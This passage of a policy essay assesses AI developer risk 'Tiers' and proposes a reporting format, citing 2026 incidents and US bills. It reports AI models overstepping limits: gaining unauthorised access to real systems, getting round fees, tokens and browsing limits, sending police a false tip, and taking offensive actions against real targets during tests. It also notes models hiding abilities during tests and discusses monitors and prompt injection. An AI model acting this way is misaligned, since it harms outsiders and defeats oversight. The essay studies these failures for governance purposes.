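The process worked when Anthropic decided whether to release Mythos publicly. Anthropic recognised what the model could do and kept it from general use, which corresponds to stopping in the illustration.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting agents based on the model run more widely in-house. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. A one-day test can't show much about how a model behaves in long-running tasks, so even a developer that tests every model before use, as the illustration recommends, will miss some problems.

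In early April, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was "growing faster than our defenses". Its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and employees were running more autonomous agents than the old monitoring could handle. Anthropic gave security priority over other work, including research where necessary, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. The process worked, but late, since Anthropic closed much of the gap only after the model had been in use for a couple of months.

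In another case, the process failed outright. Contractors rate the answers of Anthropic's models on what the company calls human feedback platforms, which had been running without the filters against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has corrected its February risk report, which "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company rated the risk as very low in February and now rates it as low.

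An outside tip in April exposed another weakness on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited it to get an API key, a credential that gives software access to the models, and had used models outside their assigned work. This access stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, an early version of the restricted model, with no filter blocking biological questions. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

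Anthropic responded very quickly once it knew of the problem, but it learned of it from someone else. The February report may be more instructive for assigning Tiers. An assessor would have seen a dated report that covered the company's risks and arrived on schedule, as Tier 3 requires. Its risk rating was too low because nobody had listed the platforms for assessment.

### Unintended actions that took months to find

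On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected to the internet.

Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress point out that the earliest of the three had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The company concedes part of this, saying that in most evaluations it had only run automated checks on a sample of the records after the fact.

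The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, but it missed a batch. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found that batch in August, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The controls failed in all four incidents because the test environments were open when they should have been sealed. The review process caught incidents late, by about three months in one case and more than six in another, and it started only after a competitor's announcement.

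In October the company reported a milder set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic said Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or a fee that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. But Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they happened. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether such behaviour is becoming more common.

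One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they "did not rule out form submissions".

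The website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), they first heard about it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

The control failed here because the instructions had a gap. The process did work, but late. The case supports the assumption that a developer can take about three months to notice a problem. It gives little support to the third premise, because Haiku 4.5 was far from the frontier in July 2026 and a model with no new abilities could have filled in the same form.

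Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, which is close to stopping use until a control works. The company reports that the new tools blocked every case it had described. This is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding because its engineers already knew what those cases looked like.

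### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI isn't a developer, so it has no Tier on the rewritten scale, but its July incident fits the third premise better than any of Anthropic's. AISI was testing how well several models could solve a hacking exercise. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do at their best. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs a model took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

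AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access, having judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

Some of the exercises were also misconfigured, which made them appear impossible to the model within the rules, and nobody had told it not to target real people. But in some runs the model overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut everything down within an hour.

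AISI's controls failed and it reviewed an old assumption too late, but its emergency response worked. AISI then paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only once the new controls were in place (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In a later analysis of the models' behaviour, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

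Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing them to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, and nearly all these incidents happened in tests or on internal platforms. They are better evidence about the control gap inside developers and their partners than about the products most people use. Developers also run new models internally first, often with fewer filters.

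### What a defender of the Tiers can reply

Tier 4 calls for an effective and timely response to threats. On a strict reading, a developer whose controls have not kept up with its models is no longer at Tier 4, so its Tier does change when the risk rises. This objection shows that the first premise is too strong for Tier 4.

But the strict reading requires a recent test of the current controls on the current model. An assessor who graded Anthropic in March 2026 would have known nothing about the January incident, because the company didn't know about it until August at the earliest, and her grade would have stood until then. Unless assessors repeat the tests whenever the model changes, Tier 4 goes back to describing procedures. If they do repeat them, the public can get most of what it needs to know about the gap from the results, and the Tier adds little.

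A Tier 4 developer can also forecast wrongly. Suppose its best model is at half the threshold. The developer expects capability to double in four months and immediately starts building a control that takes four months. If capability instead doubles every two months, the model crosses the threshold after two months and reaches twice the threshold by the time the control is ready. The developer planned ahead and still went two months without a control it needed, though it would have done much worse without the forecast.

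A defender might also say, probably correctly, that good process makes a developer more likely to stop. A company that tests its models on schedule and has a named person in charge will at least know it has a decision to make. Anthropic restricted Mythos and paused some of its training, and a developer that never ran the tests would have had no reason to do either.

The developers with the best procedures also tend to have the most dangerous models. Suppose a rigorous developer stops nine times out of ten when a model crosses a threshold, and a careless one stops half the time. If the rigorous developer's models cross five thresholds a year and the careless developer's models cross one, each goes ahead without adequate controls once every two years on average. The public is exposed equally often, even though the rigorous developer is much better at managing risk. The public may be worse off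 with the rigorous developer, since a more capable model can do more damage each time.

The last reply is that a low Tier is still a warning, even if a high one is only weakly reassuring. This seems right, because a developer at Tier 1 has no regular way to learn that its model has crossed a threshold, so the wait before discovery, *w* in the formula, has no upper limit. Its current model may be harmless, but nobody has checked, and the next one may not be. A low Tier is therefore more informative than a high one. A regulator could reasonably investigate every developer at Tier 1, but a Tier 4 grade wouldn't justify an exemption.

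### When no adequate control exists

In the illustration, four months of work is assumed to produce a working control, but for some dangers nobody knows how to build one. Stelling and colleagues describe the measures against loss of control, in which a model acts in ways its developer can't correct or stop, as "vastly underdeveloped". For this danger, safety frameworks typically describe research the company hopes to do rather than list controls.

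For such a danger, *c* is unknown and might be many years. Reviewing more often helps only a little, because it shortens *w*, the part of the delay that was already short. The developer can keep the gap closed by not building or not using a model above the threshold. Otherwise, the gap grows for as long as capability keeps growing.

Developers have some partial measures, such as monitors that read a model's reasoning or block its actions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the industry's efforts here "entirely inadequate", and some objected that "detection is not prevention". That objection may be a little harsh, since a monitor can prevent an action by stopping it before the model carries it out, but only if the monitor recognises the action.

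Stelling and colleagues list three arguments a developer can make when it lacks strong evidence from its controls: that the model can't cause the harm, that the controls would stop the model even if it could, or that the model wouldn't try. The first argument stops holding as models improve, and this may go unnoticed because a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities during a test. The second depends on the underdeveloped controls.

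The events of 2026 weaken the third argument. When Anthropic edited a transcript from one of its incidents to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions. Anthropic stresses that its models were only trying to solve the exercise they had been given, and that in some cases they tried to stop. This is very different from a model seeking power for itself. But a developer can no longer support a claim that its model won't harm outsiders just by pointing out that it was trained not to.

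A developer might have a framework that sets a threshold for loss of control, fixes dates for tests and names an officer who decides. Suppose the tests show that a model has crossed the threshold. The officer records the result, convenes the right committee and asks for the control that the developer promised in the framework to develop. The engineers don't have one and can't say when they will. Everyone has followed the procedure so far. If the framework allows both choices, the developer is at Tier 3 whether the officer now shuts the model down or lets 5,000 employees keep using it while the research continues. Stelling and colleagues recommend a firm commitment to pause, which would settle that choice in advance.

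This developer couldn't reach the rewritten Tier 4, which requires working controls before the model crosses the threshold. The rubric works in this case, but it wouldn't help with dangers the framework doesn't mention. Most of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. If a danger has no threshold, no test can show that a model has crossed one, and a developer can meet every condition of its Tier while that risk grows.

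## What to report alongside a Tier

An assessor can give a developer Tier 4 and still warn that its controls are no longer adequate for its newest model, as long as she reports the two findings separately. To support the warning, she needs measures that relate the level of protection to a particular danger. Several such measures exist, but each has a weakness.

### Security levels defined by the attacker

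In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. It defined each level by the kind of attacker a developer at that level can probably keep out, and gave rough figures for that attacker's resources.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
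| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable states | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Suppose 900 employees can copy a developer's weights from a server. The company reviews the access list every quarter, trains its staff and learns from its incidents. These practices fit a high Tier, but a gang could bribe one of the 900 employees, so the company is below level 3. A smaller company with few written procedures might protect its weights better if it keeps them on an isolated network with a connection too slow to copy them out.

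The level a developer needs depends on its model, since a thief gains little from weights no better than those anyone can download.

Claims to the higher levels are hard to check because a clean record proves little. A claim to level 4 is therefore mostly an expert judgement about the design of the developer's defences. The budgets assumed for attackers also go out of date. Mythos could sometimes write a working exploit for less than $50, so an amateur with $1,000 and a strong model may now manage what RAND expected of a professional. And the levels cover only theft, not what paying customers do with the model.

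### Paired thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers set thresholds in pairs. The first is for a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. The second is for a key control indicator, a measurable sign of protection such as the share of attackers that the filters stop. Once a model reaches the first threshold, its controls must reach the second. If they can't, the developer pauses development until they can.

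The developer's risk tolerance connects the two thresholds, and any two of these three quantities determine the third. Suppose *N* criminal groups a year try to use a model to attack a power grid. A group that gets the model's full help succeeds with probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of the groups get past the filters. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then

*N* × *p* × *f*.

If there are 20 groups, *p* is 5 per cent and the developer tolerates 0.01 successful attacks a year (roughly a 1 per cent chance of one), *f* can be at most 1 per cent. If a new model raises *p* to 20 per cent, *f* can be at most 0.25 per cent, so the filters can fail only a quarter as often.

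Campos and colleagues point out that developers have few controls against the worst risks and often have to treat the strength of those controls as fixed. In the example, a developer that can't get *f* below 1 per cent has to keep *p* at or below 5 per cent, which limits how capable its model may be.

Most developers have capability thresholds, but they rarely have a measurable standard for safeguards. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that counts both companies as members. An outsider can't check either phrase against a test result.

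The weakness of paired thresholds is that someone has to estimate the numbers. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, who might estimate, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to complete before a gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. Experts can be badly wrong. If 100 groups attack the grid instead of the estimated 20, a developer that meets its thresholds exactly runs five times the risk it said it would tolerate.

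The US aviation regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying for a single aircraft. It can set such a limit partly because engineers have decades of data on how parts fail, while developers of frontier models have no comparable data.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them for regulators. Campos and colleagues report that by early 2025, researchers were making increasingly concrete proposals for safety cases about hacking by language models and models that act against their developers' wishes.

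Suppose a developer wants to show that customers can't use its model to break into a hospital's network. It might argue as follows:

1. With its filters off, the model fails at break-ins of this difficulty.
2. The testers tried hard enough that they would have found the ability if the model had it.
3. Customers won't have any tools that the testers lacked.

Each step needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge any of them. If customers can connect the model to hacking software that the testers never tried, the third step is false and the conclusion no longer follows. A Tier contains no claim this specific for a reviewer to challenge.

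The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire risk. A developer whose last six models caused no disaster could easily make the same mistake, so someone who gains nothing from the launch should try to refute the case before the company acts on it.

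### Measured results

An assessor can also record how well the controls performed. Bengio and colleagues present developers' figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate fell across major models released up to July 2025, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

Such a figure means little without the number of attempts. If the attempts were independent, the same model would stop about 93 per cent of single attempts, and its developer could truthfully advertise that rate.

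If anyone can download a model, its developer should also report how the safeguards perform after retraining. Bengio and colleagues report that training a model on fewer than 100 examples can reverse some attempts to remove harmful knowledge from it.

For each incident, the useful figures are how long the developer took to notice it and how long it then took to fix it. AISI shut down its July tests within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but the model had been misbehaving for three days. Reporting only the one-hour shutdown would make the response look much better than it was.

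Averages of these times can mislead because they leave out incidents the company hasn't found. A company that noticed nine incidents after two days each can report an average of two days. If it later finds a tenth that ran for 200 days, the average rises to almost 22. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by staging incidents, since she knows when each one began.

Comparing companies also requires a common definition of an incident, which may take years to agree on. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents are "critical" enough to report.

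### A one-page format

The format below puts these measures next to the Tiers. It is a proposal that no assessor has used.

- **Governance Tier and management Tier**, as separate grades.
- **Lowest Function**, with its Tier and the reason.
- **Model covered.** This should be the most capable model that anyone uses, including the developer's own staff. Otherwise a developer could submit an older, safer one.
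- **Control gap in each risk domain.** The assessor writes "none found", "open" or "unknown", and states what the model can do and what the controls have been shown to handle.
- **Evidence seen**, including who ran the tests.
- **Expiry**, as a date and a list of events that void the page sooner.

An item marked "unknown" deserves as much caution as one marked "open". Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards because they couldn't rule out through testing that new models might help someone make a biological weapon.

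The assessor should measure every gap against a fixed standard, not against whatever rivals have already released. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep".

Here are the pages for two invented developers, Larch and Sorrel.

| | Larch | Sorrel |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Management | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Lowest Function | Tier 4 (all six) | Tier 1, Respond: no written plan for incidents |
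| Model covered | Larch 6, November version; staff and customers use it, with internet access | Sorrel 2, May version; staff and customers use it, without internet access |
| Gap: biological weapons | None found. Eight specialists attacked the filters for a month without getting usable instructions. | None found. The model is well below the threshold with its filters off. |
| Gap: cyberattacks | Open. The model completes break-ins that would take an expert 30 hours. Larch has tested its monitoring only on break-ins of up to 8 hours. | None found. With its filters off, the model fails at break-ins that would take an expert one hour. |
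| Gap: loss of control | Unknown. The model scores below the threshold but often recognises that it is in a test. | None found. The model loses track of any task after about 20 minutes. |
| Gap: theft of weights | Unknown. Testers posing as a criminal gang failed to copy the weights (RAND level 3). Nobody has tested the defences against a state's methods. | None found. Security is at RAND level 2, and anyone can download equally capable models. |
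| Evidence seen | 60 test records, 15 staff interviews, the auditor's own attack on the biology filters, Larch's own cyberattack results | The written policy, 12 test records (three without dates), three weeks of tests by an outside laboratory |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or sooner if Larch changes the model, gives it new tools or has a serious incident | 1 June 2027, or sooner if Sorrel puts a new model into use, adds internet access or releases the weights |

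Larch earned its Tier. In January it forecast that its model would cross the cyberattack threshold by autumn, and by August it had built and tested the monitoring. The model crossed the threshold in September. The November version can work on a problem for much longer, and its hacking ability far exceeds anything in the August tests. Larch has not broken any rule, because its framework has no higher cyberattack threshold that would require new tests.

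Sorrel's process is mediocre, but its model can't do much harm yet. The low Tier still matters, because a company with no plan for incidents will be in trouble if its next model is much more capable.

### Who could use the page

The two pages would lead most readers to different decisions from the Tiers alone.

| Reader | Likely conclusion from the Tiers | Likely conclusion from the full pages |
|---|---|---|
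| A director of Larch | The company is doing well, so the board has nothing to decide. | The board should ask whether to limit long-running tasks until the monitoring passes a new test. |
| An insurer | Larch deserves the lower premium. | Sorrel is the smaller risk this year. Larch should pay more for cover against cyberattacks. |
| A hospital choosing a supplier | Larch is safer. | Larch's model needs strict limits on what it can reach in the hospital's network. Sorrel needs a plan for incidents. |
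| A regulator with one inspection team | Inspect Sorrel first. | Inspect Larch now. Tell Sorrel to write its plan before it trains another model. |

Boards could probably use the page most easily, since they can demand the evidence behind it. Campos and colleagues want a named person to own each risk, the board to oversee how executives manage it, and an independent audit function to challenge them. The director could therefore ask who owns the cyberattack gap and when that person expects to close it. But a board that answers to shareholders may accept a gap that mainly endangers other people.

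An insurer has a financial reason to check the evidence, because it pays when the page is wrong. It could also require a valid page for cover, so Larch would need a new assessment after each major change to its model. But insurers cap what they pay, so the premium would reflect common, moderate losses much better than catastrophes.

Buyers can write the expiry conditions into a contract, so the supplier has to tell them when a page lapses. But they have less reason to care about dangers to third parties. A hospital might worry a lot about its patients' records and hardly at all about whether another customer could use the same model to attack a bank.

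Regulators have the strongest reason to look at the gaps, and could require every developer to provide the page. They would also need the confidential details, but "Open: cyberattacks" is enough for the public version.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they judge the company's process and how much they judge the model.

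| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill, revised since July | Bill, introduced in December | Discussion draft |
| Who assesses | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main check on the company | Audits of its safety framework (July text) | Less central than licensing | Required safety frameworks and incident reports |
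| Main check on the model | Emergency orders | Approval before release | Tests against government standards before internal or external use |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a Tier. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version on 23 July, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, so some details below may have changed.

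The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has "substantially complied" with its own safety framework. This is nearly the same as the test for the rewritten Tier 3, which is whether staff follow the framework as written. The largest developers must also hire a licensed organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework and the controls are adequate. This second check also covers the company's internal use of models.

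The standard for "adequate" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One advantage is that Congress sets this standard rather than the developer, but it puts no upper limit on acceptable risk. If assessors expected a model to cure several diseases, they could approve it despite a considerable chance of disaster.

An assessor can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable protection, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives assessors a reason to check more than the paperwork.

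Under the July text, the government would judge a model directly only in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Larch's gap might not justify an order, because an untested control isn't proof of an imminent catastrophe.

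Two other details of the July text would limit what the government learns. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, so a company that takes eleven weeks to notice an incident can still report it on time. The rules also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training rather than on what a model can do. The regulator may raise that figure but not lower it, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the rules.

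The MONITOR Act focuses more directly on the model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Licensing could keep a model like Larch's from customers until the monitoring passed a new test. But if the licence covers only release, employees could keep using the model without one.

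The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. The outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published in November includes process requirements, such as safety frameworks and incident reports, along with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the later draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give them a reason to care about harm to outsiders.

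The draft would also let the government require developers to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities". The other checks can find a control gap or stop a model that has one. A limit on growth could make such gaps open more slowly by giving engineers more time to build and test each control.

Both bills that require every model to be checked before use would need enough skilled assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology raised the same problem about a different proposal, which would let developers release a model if government evaluators missed their deadline. Such a check depends on evaluators having the capacity to finish on time. If developers had to wait for the evaluation instead, a shortage of evaluators would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and the government would come under pressure to approve them quickly.

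Hashim and colleagues think time is the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If capability doubled every four months, models would be about 23 times as capable by then.
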